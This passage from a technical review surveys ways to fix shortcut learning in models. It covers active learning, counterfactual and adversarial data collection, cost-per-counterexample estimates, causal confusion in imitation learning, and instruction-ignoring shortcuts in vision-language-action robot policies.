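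The table compares active learning with labelling the same number of examples at random. The last column shows how many times fewer labels active learning needed to match the final accuracy of random labelling.

| Dataset | Task | Gain in accuracy | Saving in labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird or waterbird, with the background as the cue | 11 points | 5 times |
| iWildCam | Animal species in photographs from new camera locations | 9 points | 1.8 times |
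| Treeperson | Whether a photograph shows a person, with trees and buildings as cues | 2 points | 1.6 times |
| Amazon | Star ratings of reviews by new reviewers | 1 point | 1.3 times |

In the Waterbirds training data, 95% of the birds were on their usual background. With active learning, the model selected the mismatched birds for labelling far more often than random selection would have, although it was given no indication that backgrounds mattered. Accuracy on those birds rose by 25 points on average. Active learning helped more when the mismatched birds were rarer.

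When the same kind of network started from random weights instead of pretrained ones, active learning gave no improvement or made it worse. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes the bird and the background easier to tell apart, so that unusual combinations stand out. Their evidence for this is thin. Before fine-tuning, a linear probe identified the four combinations of bird and background with 40% accuracy in the pretrained network and 31% in the untrained one, compared with 25% for guessing. Active learning also failed to beat labelling randomly chosen images in preliminary tests on tumour tissue and satellite images, which look very different from the photographs used in pretraining. The clinic's X-rays may have the same problem.

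Label savings are smaller on ordinary benchmarks than on Waterbirds. *Plex* (2022) reports that pretrained image models needed roughly 20% to 30% fewer labels when they selected examples by the gap between their two most probable answers. In an experiment in *Towards General and Efficient Active Learning* (2021), a pretrained network selected CIFAR-10 images for a second network to train on from random weights. Using the pretrained selector usually made the second network worse. This suggests that examples chosen for one model may not suit another, though it doesn't directly contradict Tamkin and colleagues because the selection rule also differed.

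### When the model is confident in its shortcut

Active learning can miss the very examples that would expose a shortcut. Suppose a model scores films by adding weighted evidence from the lungs and the stamp, each +1 for pneumonia or −1 for healthy, and squashes the total into a probability. Its confidence depends on the two weights:

| Weight on lungs | Weight on stamp | Confidence when they agree | Confidence when they disagree |
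|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 92% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 99% | 97% |
| 0 | 2.5 | 92% | 92% |

The model in the top row has low confidence on counterexamples, so active learning selects them. The model in the bottom row does not use the lungs and is as confident when it is wrong as when it is right, so active learning would select counterexamples for it only by chance.

The middle row is probably closer to how a strong shortcut behaves in practice. Counterexamples still get slightly lower confidence than other films, but a real pool also contains blurred films where the model is only 60% confident. If there are 500 blurred films and the clinic can afford 300 labels, it may label no counterexamples at all, whereas random labelling would probably have found a few.

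Tamkin and colleagues did not test this case. Their models learned the shortcut from a small labelled set, not from pretraining, and presumably gave some weight to the bird from the start. They mention separate research on finding confident errors. A simple precaution is to use part of the labelling budget on films chosen at random.

If the clinic already knows the cue, it can use it to choose which films to label instead. In the earlier example of 1,000 films, 60 were counterexamples, so labelling films at random would yield 6%. Of the 220 stamped films, 40 showed healthy patients, so labelling only stamped films raises the yield to 18%. But only 20 of the 780 unstamped films showed pneumonia. The model is likely to miss these cases, and they remain expensive to find because labelling unstamped films yields only 2.6%.

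Neither method can find an example that isn't in the pool, so if the clinic has no stamped films of healthy patients, someone has to make them.

### Counterfactual editing

For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid online workers to make counterexamples for text. They gave each of 2,500 film reviews to two workers, who had to turn a positive review into a negative one, or the reverse, while keeping it coherent and changing nothing unnecessary. One worker changed "worst" to "wildest" and the rating from 3 stars to 8. Workers also edited sentence pairs from SNLI, a dataset for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and three other workers checked each result. The researchers rejected about 2% of the edited reviews and 9% of the sentence pairs.

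Suppose most reviews of horror films are negative, so the word "horror" predicts a negative review. If editors reverse the sentiment of each review but keep that word, every review containing it appears once as negative and once as positive, and the word no longer predicts the label. The same is true of every other feature the editors leave unchanged, including cues nobody has noticed, whereas group balancing requires someone to identify the cue first.

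The table gives the accuracy of BERT, an early pretrained language model, after fine-tuning on 3,400 reviews.

| Test data | Original reviews only | Half originals, half edits |
|---|---|---|
| Original film reviews | 90.2% | 88.5% |
| Edited film reviews | 86.1% | 95.1% |
| Amazon reviews | 80.0% | 85.1% |
| Twitter posts | 79.3% | 82.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 85.3% | 89.4% |

Editing slightly lowered accuracy on reviews like the originals but raised it in three new settings, so the repair worked beyond the known counterexamples. BERT had less to repair than simpler models. After training on 1,700 original reviews, a linear classifier scored 80.0% on original reviews and 51.0% on edited ones, while BERT scored 87.4% and 82.2%.

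### Why edited data can fail to generalize

Editing makes every unedited feature uninformative, and some of those features may be core features. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) gives the example of a sentence about two children eating. An editor can make it false by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If every editor changes the verb, the number appears equally often with both answers, and a model can learn to ignore it.

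They analyse the problem with a linear model, which a version with three features illustrates. Each feature averages +1 for one answer and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1 around each average. Two are core features and the third is a spurious cue. The table shows the weights that minimise squared error and the resulting accuracy in two new settings.

| Training data | Weights (core, core, cue) | Cue uninformative | Cue reversed |
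|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 87.6% | 71.8% |
| Edits change both core features | 1/3, 1/3, 0 | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| Edits change one core feature | 1/2, 0, 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% |

Incomplete edits remove the shortcut but also half of the useful evidence. The model then does worse than one trained on unedited data if the cue is uninformative in the new setting, and better if the cue suggests the wrong answer.

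Joshi and He found the same weakness in real data. They sorted the edited sentence pairs by type of edit and fine-tuned RoBERTa on 1,400 examples at a time, half of them edits of a single type. After training on insertions, the model was right on 79.3% of new insertions, compared with 74.9% after training on ordinary data. But it did worse than after training on ordinary data when an editor had replaced a word (67.8% compared with 75.2%) or changed a negation (55.0% compared with 69.3%).

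Including more types of edit in the same total number of examples improved accuracy on MultiNLI, whose sentence pairs come from other kinds of text. Collecting more edited data did not have the same effect. Edited data beat ordinary data on MultiNLI only when there were fewer than about 2,000 examples. Edits made little difference to BERT (60.2% with edits, 59.7% without) and hurt the stronger RoBERTa (70.0% with edits, 73.8% without). *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) also concludes that edited pairs help no more than the same number of new ordinary pairs.

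Editing can even strengthen a shortcut. Inserting "not" is an easy way to make two sentences contradict each other, and many editors did this, so the edited data linked negation to contradiction more closely than the original data had. On a challenge set where negation words appeared without a contradiction, accuracy was 49.6% after training on edited data and 57.5% after training on ordinary data.

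These results look less favourable than those for film reviews, possibly because editors can change a greater variety of things in a long review than in a short sentence. A developer who commissions edits should therefore set a quota for each type of edit and test the model on types it hasn't trained on.

### Adversarial collection

Adversarial collection leaves annotators free to look for any weakness. The best-known dataset of this kind comes from Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*. Each round of collection worked as follows:

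1. A worker saw a short passage and a target answer, for example that the new sentence must follow from the passage.
2. The worker wrote a sentence to fit that answer and saw the model's prediction at once.
3. If the model was right, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten times later. If it was wrong, the worker explained why they thought it had failed.
4. Two other people checked the answer, and a third settled disagreements.
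5. The researchers trained a stronger model that included the new data and used it in the next round.

One passage described the assassination of a journalist. An annotator wrote that another person "laid waste to" the journalist, and the model didn't classify this statement as following from the passage. Over three rounds, Nie and colleagues collected about 163,000 training examples, including many that the model had classified correctly.

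Finding errors became harder as the models improved. In the first round, the checkers confirmed model errors on 18.3% of the sentences. This fell to 8.1% in the second round and was 8.6% in the third, which added new kinds of text.

The data helped on the same kind of test. RoBERTa's accuracy on second-round test examples rose from 24.2% to 48.9%, while its accuracy on ordinary SNLI pairs stayed almost the same. Nie and colleagues also used a set of stress tests aimed at known weaknesses, and describe the new data as particularly useful for four of them, including negation and word overlap. Comparing RoBERTa with and without the new data supports this for only two of the four:

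| Stress test | Without adversarial data | With adversarial data |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical reasoning | 62.1% | 80.6% |
| Antonyms | 81.6% | 85.9% |
| Negation | 61.9% | 62.2% |
| Word overlap | 67.9% | 67.4% |

The annotators had often written about dates, ages and other numbers, which probably explains the large gain in numerical reasoning. The negation and word-overlap shortcuts, which they weren't trying to repair, barely changed. Adversarial collection finds the errors people happen to think of, so a developer who wants to repair a particular shortcut has to direct the annotators towards it.

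Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested the procedure more strictly in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. They randomly assigned workers to write questions with or without a model to fool. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial datasets but worse on varied datasets from new settings.

One explanation is that a few rounds cover only a narrow range of errors. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) therefore ran 20 rounds. To make this affordable, the researchers used only ten passages and collected 550 sentences per round. They compared three groups of workers. One group wrote without a model, one tried to fool a model that never changed, and one tried to fool a model that the researchers updated after every round. Experts wrote a separate test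 set on the same passages without trying to fool any model.

Training on ordinary data gave the best accuracy after the first four rounds, but accuracy then levelled off. After 20 rounds, the model trained on data collected against the updated opponent reached 84.4% and made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data. Human accuracy was 93.2%. The advantage partly carried over to ALBERT, a different pretrained model, which reached 85.8% with the data collected against the updated opponent and 83.1% with ordinary data.

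The adversarial data also contained weaker cues. Among sentences that shared more than 90% of their words with the passage, 54.2% followed from it in the ordinary data and 47.3% in the adversarial data. More rounds produced a better model for those ten passages, but they didn't improve performance on HANS, a challenge set for the word-overlap shortcut, or on MultiNLI pairs from unfamiliar sources. All three models scored about the same on both as the original model had before the 20 rounds.

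### Counterexamples written by language models

A language model can do some of the editing and writing more cheaply. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) used one to rewrite reviews with the opposite sentiment, letting it make larger changes than human editors usually do. In some settings, its rewrites were better training data than human edits. Larger changes may avoid repetitive edits, but they also make the spurious feature more likely to change along with the answer, in which case the new example no longer contradicts the shortcut.

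Automatic edits can also be mislabelled. *CORE* (2022), whose method retrieves related text and edits it, reports more noise in its data than in data made under human supervision. Such noise doesn't always hurt performance. *COCO-Counterfactuals* (2023) tested automatically generated image-caption pairs as extra training data, and keeping only the pairs that people had labelled correctly gave about the same performance as using all of them.

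Models have improved greatly since then. By 2025, Gui and Ji used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite sets of reasoning questions, though not as counterexamples. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but it may have learned the same shortcut from similar pretraining data and so may label its own examples with the shortcut's answer. It may also overuse certain words, as the editors did with "not". Joshi and He suggest having a model generate varied edits and people label them, which would catch the wrong answers. Developers would still need to check for repeated wording, for instance by training a classifier on only part of each input and testing whether it does better than chance.

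### The cost of one counterexample

Price per item is a poor guide to the cost of these methods, because most items may not be counterexamples. The useful figure is

cost per counterexample = price per item ÷ fraction of items that are counterexamples.

Suppose a developer needs 500 counterexamples and labels cost $0.50 each (all prices here are invented). If 2% of randomly chosen items are counterexamples, the developer has to buy 25,000 labels for $12,500. If annotators instead write items at $2 each and 60% are counterexamples, the developer needs about 833 items, which cost about $1,667. Random labelling is cheaper only when more than 15% of the pool are counterexamples.

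Kaushik and colleagues paid workers $0.65 per revision and $0.15 per verification. Revising a review took about five minutes. They spent $10,778.14 in total and kept 2,440 edited reviews and 9,064 edited sentence pairs, which comes to about $0.94 per edit kept.

Editing is most efficient when counterexamples are rare, which is when random labelling is least efficient. If an editor changes the answer but leaves the cue alone, any example that agreed with the shortcut becomes a counterexample. So if only 2% of the originals are counterexamples, this kind of edit turns the other 98% into counterexamples.

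Nie and colleagues report times instead of prices, so the cost estimates in the table are rough. Dividing their average time by their average number of attempts gives about 59 seconds per attempt in the first round and 44 in the third. The estimates assume pay of $7.80 an hour (equivalent to $0.65 for five minutes) and two verifications at $0.15 for each apparent error. They leave out bonuses and third opinions.

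| Method | Price per item | Yield | Cost per counterexample | Cost of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labelling, one person per item | $0.15 | 2% (assumed) | $7.50 | $3,750 |
| Random labelling, three people per item | $0.45 | 2% (assumed) | $22.50 | $11,250 |
| Counterfactual editing | $0.94 | 98% (assumed) | $0.96 | $480 |
| Adversarial collection, first round | $0.216 | 18.3% | $1.18 | $590 |
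| Adversarial collection, third round | $0.149 | 8.6% | $1.73 | $865 |

These prices are for short English texts in about 2019, at pay rates close to the US minimum wage. They leave out the researchers' own work. Kaushik and colleagues, for example, inspected every edited review by hand over four weeks.

The figures for adversarial collection also understate the cost because they count every confirmed error as useful. If only a quarter of the errors come from the shortcut the developer wants to repair, the first-round cost rises from $1.18 per confirmed error to about $4.71 per useful counterexample. Wallace and colleagues estimate that an adversarial example costs about twice as much as an ordinary one, but consider it better value because additional ordinary examples soon stopped helping.

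Editing is cheap, but a $0.96 edit that repeats the same change as hundreds of others may add less than a new example written from scratch. The number of counterexamples needed also varies by shortcut, as the earlier fine-tuning experiments showed.

The same formula applies to expert labels, though the amounts differ. If a radiologist charged an illustrative $10 per film, random labelling with a yield of 6% would cost $167 per counterexample. Labelling only the stamped films, with a yield of 18%, would cost $55. The clinic could spend even less by pasting stamps onto films it already knows to be healthy, much as Le and colleagues pasted patches onto skin lesions. This costs almost nothing per film, but someone must first discover that the stamp is the problem.

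### The cost of finding the shortcut

With discovery included, the total cost is

*D* + *np*/*f*,

where *D* is the cost of finding out what the shortcut is, *n* is the number of counterexamples needed, *p* is the price per item and *f* is the yield.

Labels are usually a small part of *D*. If 2% of items are counterexamples, a random sample of 149 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. One error is rarely enough to show a pattern, so the developer may want about 20 counterexamples, which takes around 1,000 labels, or $150 at the published price of $0.15. Someone then has to work out what the errors have in common and confirm it by adding or removing the suspected cue. If this takes an engineer 40 hours at $100 an hour (again an invented rate), it adds $4,000. The two totals in the first illustration rise to $16,500 and about $5,667, so the more expensive method costs 2.9 times as much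 as the cheaper one instead of 7.5 times.

Some methods let a developer postpone the cost of identifying the cue. Editors can balance a cue that nobody has named, and adversarial writers can find errors without knowing the cause. The explanations that Nie and colleagues collected with each error also give an analyst a starting point for finding the cue. But the developer still has to identify it to measure worst-group accuracy or check whether the model relies on it. If 500 edits cost $0.96 each and the analysis costs $4,000, the analysis would make up almost 90% of the total, though the developer could reuse the result for every later model with the same shortcut.

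## Collecting data while the model acts and what it costs

Annotators supply counterexamples by labelling, editing or writing inputs. When a model drives a car or moves a robot arm, its own actions also change what its cameras capture next. Its mistakes can take it into situations that nobody recorded, where a shortcut that looked harmless may fail completely. These mistakes can also produce the counterexamples needed to repair the shortcut.

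### Causal confusion

In imitation learning, a developer records an expert doing a task and trains a policy, a model that chooses actions, to do what the expert did. The policy can learn a shortcut called causal confusion, in which it bases its actions on something that accompanied the expert's actions but did not cause them. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a policy that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on when the driver brakes, and the policy learns to brake only when the light is on. A second policy, trained with the dashboard covered, drives well despite having less information.

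Ordinary tests can easily miss this. Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames, the driver brakes for 50 frames in a row, and the light reacts one frame late. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only on the first frame of braking and the first frame after it, so its accuracy is 99.8%. It would score about the same on other recordings. On the road it never brakes, because the light is off at the start and only braking turns it on.

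De Haan and colleagues reproduced the problem by adding the previous action to the inputs of policies for two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. All the policies had almost no error on held-out recordings. When they acted, the policies with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to match the others, or never matched them. In Pong, the policy that saw its previous action predicted the expert's actions better but played worse.

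The paper also cites an experiment by Dequan Wang and colleagues in a realistic driving game, where nobody had deliberately added a cue. A policy that received the car's past positions predicted the recorded driving better than one that didn't, but it drove about half as far and had 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other policy.

### DAgger and its error bounds

The standard remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011. It works as follows:

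1. Train a policy on the expert's recordings.
2. Let the policy act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and retrain the policy.
5. Repeat, and keep the version that performs best.

In the driving example, the policy approaches a pedestrian without braking. The light is off, and the expert labels every frame "brake". Each of these frames is a counterexample to the shortcut, while a recording of the expert contains only one such frame per stop. If the policy does start braking, the light keeps it braking after the road has cleared, and the expert labels those frames "drive on". The developer doesn't need to know that the light is the problem, because following the shortcut leads the policy into states where the shortcut gives the wrong action.

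The theory behind DAgger compares how fast mistakes can accumulate under DAgger and under plain imitation. Suppose a policy picks the wrong action with probability *e* in the states the expert visited, and the task lasts *T* steps. In the worst case, the first mistake takes the policy somewhere the recordings don't cover, and all its later actions are wrong too. A first mistake at step *t* then means *T* − *t* + 1 wrong actions in total. Summing *e*(*T* − *t* + 1) over all the steps gives *eT*(*T* + 1)/2, so the bound for plain imitation is of order *eT*². The bound for DAgger is of order *eT*.

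With *e* = 0.01 and *T* = 100, the bound *eT*² is 100 wrong actions, which guarantees nothing because the task has only 100 steps. The sum above overcounts because a policy can make its first mistake only once. The exact worst-case average is about 37 wrong actions. For DAgger, the bound *eT* is 1.

The better bound depends on three assumptions. First, the policy must reach the error rate *e* in the states it visits itself, which may be harder than reaching it on the expert's recordings. Second, the developer must run enough rounds for the retrained policies to do about as well, on average, as the best single policy could on the same states. Third, mistakes must be recoverable. If each mistake adds at most *u* to the total cost, the bound is *ueT*. If a driver drifts out of lane and needs ten steps to return, *u* is about 10. If the car goes off a cliff, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the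 bound is of order *eT*² again.

### Testing which inputs matter

DAgger can require a great many answers from the expert. De Haan and colleagues tried to reduce the number by looking directly for the inputs that caused the expert's actions. During training, they hid a random selection of the inputs and told the network which ones remained. The network computes

π_G(*X*) = *f*([*X* ⊙ *G*, *G*]),

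where *X* lists the inputs and *G* has a 1 for each visible input and a 0 for each hidden one. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry (⊙) hides the rest. A single network thereby learns a policy for every possible selection. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with 14 inputs, there are 2¹⁴ = 16,384 of them.

The recordings aren't enough to determine which selection of inputs is right, so the method has to experiment. One version queries the expert about the states where the policies disagree most. The other runs different policies and records the total reward of each episode. After every episode, a linear model estimates how much each input helps or hurts, so the method doesn't have to try all 16,384 selections. This version uses the reward only to choose between policies, not to train them.

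Letting the policies act worked better. After tens of episodes in Hopper and in MountainCar, where a weak car has to climb a hill, it came close to the performance of policies without the misleading input. Asking the expert closed part of the gap and got higher rewards than DAgger with far fewer questions. DAgger needed hundreds of answers in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper to reach similar rewards. Asking the expert didn't help in the Atari games, and de Haan and colleagues think this is because agreeing with the expert is an imperfect substitute for scoring well.

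The comparison is somewhat unfair to DAgger because the researchers had planted a single misleading input, which is the problem their method is designed to find, while DAgger also corrects mistakes unrelated to shortcuts. Their method also needs the cause and the cue to be in separate inputs. When they mixed MountainCar's three inputs so that each new input combined all three, the reward fell from −140 to −165 for the version that questions an expert and from −137 to −145 for the version that runs the policies.

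In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) propose varying the starting state, such as the positions and speeds of the car and the pedestrian, and recording the expert from each start. This requires no further questions or rewards. The method keeps an input if some part of the starting state is statistically related both to that input and to the expert's next actions, and hides it otherwise. Under the paper's assumptions, this never hides a true cause, though it may leave some misleading inputs in place. The paper illustrates the method on only two simple simulated systems, and the expert has to make new recordings from the chosen starts.

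### When existing recordings are enough

In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) question whether causal confusion needs a causal remedy. They see it as a case of covariate shift, where a model's inputs in use are distributed differently from those in training. They distinguish three situations.

In the easiest case, the policy is flexible enough to reproduce the expert exactly and the recordings are plentiful, so the error *e* and *eT*² both approach 0. The rule based on the brake light still gets two frames wrong in every stop, so a policy that also fits those frames has to respond to the pedestrian.

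In the second situation, the policy can't match the expert exactly, but it will reach only states that the expert sometimes visits. If the policy reaches no state more than *K* times as often as the expert, its error rate in the states it reaches is at most *Ke*. With *K* = 5 and *e* = 0.01, the limit is 5%. A simulator can help without the developer asking the expert more questions, because it shows which states the policy visits, and the developer can then give recordings of those states more weight. The developer needs an expert who can answer questions only in the third situation, where the policy also reaches states that the expert never visits.

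Spencer and colleagues found that plain imitation did very well on the usual benchmarks, which they consider too easy to represent real robotics. This partly matches the results of de Haan and colleagues, in which some confused policies caught up when they had enough demonstrations.

A developer who suspects that the recordings already contain counterexamples can make better use of them. Gupta, Rudner and colleagues (2023), in *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, studied policies that learn from a fixed set of recorded actions and rewards. They trained several networks to estimate how good each action is compared with the alternatives. During training, they sampled recorded steps more often when the networks disagreed on them. This resembles active learning, but it needs no new labels.

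In a small traffic simulation, a flashing tile correctly indicated whether to stop in 98% of the data. With ordinary random sampling, the policy needed four times as many training steps to overcome this cue as to learn the task without the tile. With active sampling, it took about as long as if the tile hadn't been there. In a maze where the goal was nearly always in the same corner, active sampling halved the number of steps but reached a similar final reward.

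Active sampling earned a best reward about 40% higher than random sampling in the racing game Enduro when the previous action was shown on the screen. Active sampling from 70% of the data also beat random sampling from all of it. But Gupta and colleagues chose Enduro after testing 20 Atari games, because it was one of the few in which showing the previous action caused confusion.

### Why more recordings can't correct self-delusion

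When the expert knows something that the policy can't see, hiding inputs from the policy doesn't help, and neither does recording more demonstrations of the same kind. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A sequence model, which predicts each item in a sequence from the earlier ones, learns from recordings of the expert's choices and what was in the boxes.

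The model is a perfect predictor. Before the expert acts, it gives each box a probability of ½. Once the expert opens box 1, the model predicts a prize with certainty, because the expert's choice is evidence of where the prize is.

Now the model has to choose a box without information about where the prize is, so it picks one at random. If it then treats its own choice as it treated the expert's, it again predicts a prize with certainty, although the true probability is ½. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. If θ is the box with the prize and *a* is the box the model opened, the model wrongly uses P(θ | *a*), the probability given that someone who knew the answer chose *a*. It should use P(θ | do(*a*)), where "do" means that the action was set without knowledge of θ. This equals P(θ), which is ½. A language model can make the same mistake when it makes up a statement and then treats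 it as a fact supplied by someone else.

A larger set of recordings would, if anything, make this worse, since the opened box contains the prize in every one of them. Deleting the model's actions from its input wouldn't work either, because after finding a frog, the model needs a record of which box it opened to infer that the prize is in the other one.

When the model acts at random, its choice of box doesn't predict where the prize is. If the developer adds one episode of the model's own random choices for every recording, the opened box contains the prize in 75% of the combined data. With nine such episodes per recording, the figure is 55%, close to the correct 50%. The early recordings still contribute some of the delusion, which is a reason to run DAgger for many rounds.

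The expert's answers also show the model what to do next. No recording shows anyone finding a frog in box 1, so the model has never seen the right response. An expert who watches the model find one there says "open box 2". Ortega and colleagues state that a model can learn to treat its actions as interventions if it is trained with counterfactual error signals. The expert's answer is such a signal because it gives the action the expert would have taken in the model's position.

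The problem disappears if the model can see what the expert knew, for instance if the box with the prize has a label. Often the observations reveal the hidden fact indirectly, and then the delusion does little harm.

### How separate robot datasets create shortcuts

Many robot policies of 2025 and 2026 are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers start with models pretrained on images and text, then train them on collections of demonstrations. The best-known collection, Open X-Embodiment, has more than a million episodes from many separately gathered sub-datasets. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) told three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment to put a spoon on a towel in a simulator. All three kept trying to pick up a Coke can instead, a task from a different sub-dataset.

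Their explanation is that a camera position or background reveals which sub-dataset an image comes from, and so which tasks are likely. Let *u* be the task and *v* an irrelevant factor such as the camera position. The entropy H measures uncertainty in bits, and *n* equally likely values have an entropy of log₂ *n*. The mutual information I(*u*, *v*) is the number of bits that one factor reveals about the other. Xing and colleagues normalise it as

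2 I(*u*, *v*) / (H(*u*) + H(*v*)),

which is 0 if the factors are independent and 1 if each determines the other.

Take two sub-datasets of equal size with no tasks or camera positions in common, and suppose that tasks and positions are independent within each. The result follows in four steps:

1. Both the task and the camera position reveal the sub-dataset, which is one bit. They share nothing else, so I(*u*, *v*) = 1.
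2. The entropy of the task is one bit for the sub-dataset plus the average entropy within the two: H(*u*) = 1 + ½[H(*u*₁) + H(*u*₂)]. The same holds for *v*.
3. If *C* is the sum of the four entropies within the sub-datasets, then H(*u*) + H(*v*) = 2 + *C*/2.
4. The normalised mutual information is therefore 2/(2 + *C*/2) = 4/(*C* + 4).

| Tasks and camera positions in each sub-dataset | *C* | Normalised mutual information |
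|---|---|---|
| 1 of each | 0 | 1 |
| 2 of each | 4 | 0.5 |
| 4 of each | 8 | 0.33 |
| 16 of each | 16 | 0.2 |

The mutual information stays at one bit in every row. The camera position still reveals the laboratory when there is more variety within each one, but this information becomes less useful. The camera position determines what to do when each laboratory has only one task. When each has four, it narrows eight tasks down to four, and the policy has to use the instruction to choose among them.

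Sharing tasks or camera positions between the sub-datasets weakens the link. Xing and colleagues derive an upper bound of 1 − *C*/(*C* + 4 − *L*), where *L* is the overlap, from 0 to 4. At *C* = 8, an overlap of 2 lowers the bound from 0.33 to 0.2, and full overlap lowers it to 0.

Variety in the data helps only if it's independent of the task. In one simulated experiment, researchers increased the number of camera positions from two to ten but gave each task its own position. The policy's success on new combinations of task and position dropped to zero. A laboratory that moves its camera for each new task may therefore be making its data worse.

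### Bridging data and augmentation

Xing and colleagues tested the idea on a real robot arm with π0, a pretrained vision-language-action model. They fine-tuned the model on demonstrations with one object filmed from camera position A and another filmed from position B. When the camera was at position A and they asked for the second object, the model often went for the first. They then tried adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions, to link the two sets. They also tried using an image-generating model to show each existing demonstration from the other camera position.

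| Fine-tuning data for π0 | Degree of shortcut learning | Success on swapped combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate sets | 0.6 | 0.20 |
| With the third object | 0 | 0.75 |
| With generated views | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The bridging data made the camera position a poor predictor of the task, even though nobody demonstrated the first two objects from the swapped positions, which would have been a strict counterexample. If the four combinations of object and position are equally common, the normalised mutual information between position and task falls from 1 to 0.4. From either position, the policy now has to use the instruction to choose between two objects.

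Generated views take less work because nobody has to operate the robot, but they worked less well here. Xing and colleagues also swapped objects between images, and the policy followed instructions better afterwards. They haven't tried either kind of augmentation on a collection as large as Open X-Embodiment, where the computation required and flaws in the generated images could be a problem.

### Policies that ignore instructions

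Robot datasets often have another gap, which is that each scene comes with only one task. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, express the consequence as

I(*ℓ*; *a* | *v*) ≤ H(*ℓ* | *v*),

where *ℓ* is the instruction, *a* the action and *v* the image. The left side is what the instruction reveals about the action once the policy has seen the image. The right side is how uncertain the instruction is, given the image. If every kitchen scene with a closed cabinet comes with "open the cabinet", the right side is 0, and the data give the policy no reason to read.

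A policy trained without any instructions succeeded 44.6% of the time on 24 simulated household tasks, against 47.8% for a normal policy. On a set of tasks that all share one scene, it succeeded 9.8% of the time, against 97.4% for the normal policy. A benchmark with one task per scene therefore can't show whether a policy follows instructions.

In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) built a test from scenes in LIBERO, a common simulated benchmark, by giving each scene a different instruction that the robot could in principle carry out. The table also shows results on the original tasks, with and without the instruction.

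| Policy | Original task | Original task, no instruction | New task | Did the original task instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

Lack of skill doesn't fully explain the policies' low success on new tasks, because the robots were usually doing something else competently (last column). Removing the original task's object from some of the scenes also raised average success on the new tasks from 20% to 40%.

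An instruction can also trigger a shortcut, in which the policy recalls where the named object was in training. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) moved objects to new places and recorded where the robot first closed its gripper. Five of the six policies went almost exclusively to the place where the requested object had been in training. When the researchers asked for a different object in an unchanged scene, three policies went to the scene's usual target. The other three, including π0 and usually π0.5, responded to the new instruction by going to the place where the newly requested object had been in its own training scene.

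π0.5 retained the ability to locate the moved object. The instruction influences the robot's action both through the image, where the model locates the named object, and directly from the words to the movement. Zhang and colleagues blocked each route separately. The unmodified policy reached the moved object in 29 of 200 episodes. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, while blocking the direct route raised it to 64. With objects in their usual places, blocking the direct route made almost no difference, and the robot still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes.

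This complicates the claim by Fang et al. that π0.5 fails because language influences it too little. The two tests may have revealed different shortcuts. Many of the new tasks in Fang et al.'s benchmark involve objects that appeared only in the background during fine-tuning, so the model had no learned location to associate with the instruction and may have relied on the scene instead.

### Changing the training instead of the data

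Collecting demonstrations is slow, so several groups have tried to get more out of the data they have. Lian and colleagues train a policy that sees the instruction alongside one that doesn't, and add a term that rewards the difference,

log π(*a* | *v*, *ℓ*) − log *p*(*a* | *v*),

where π is the policy with the instruction and *p* the one without. The term is large when the instruction makes the chosen action more likely than the image alone would. On four tasks in a simulator that looked different from the training data, average success rose from 55.2% to 66.5%. This is a gain in a new setting, but the test didn't pit the instruction against a misleading scene, so it's indirect evidence that the shortcut got weaker.

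Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) did test that conflict in *When Listening Becomes Easier*. They trained policies on two tasks filmed from different camera positions, then swapped the positions. Their method, task scrubbing, adds a small classifier trained to identify the task from the image features, while the features are trained to make the task harder to identify. The visual signal therefore keeps shifting, and the instruction becomes the more stable cue to the task.

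| Policy | Followed the camera position | Success after the swap | Success without the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, ordinary training | 99% | 0% | 70% |
| π0, task scrubbing | 0% | 48% | 69% |
| π0.5, ordinary training | 100% | 0% | 66% |
| π0.5, task scrubbing | 28% | 28% | 45% |

The π0.5 averages combine three training runs with different results. Scrubbing worked in two, but in the third the policy still followed the camera about 90% of the time. Even where scrubbing worked, a probe could read the task from the image features, so the policies still encoded the cue but no longer relied on it. With a simpler method that penalised attention to the image, π0 followed the camera in 68% of episodes.

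The method needs less data but still relies on counterexamples. Gerigk and colleagues chose the strength of the scrubbing for each policy partly by its success on swapped combinations, and they say there is still no way to choose it without such tests. A developer who can stage those tests on a robot could also record some demonstrations in the same setups.

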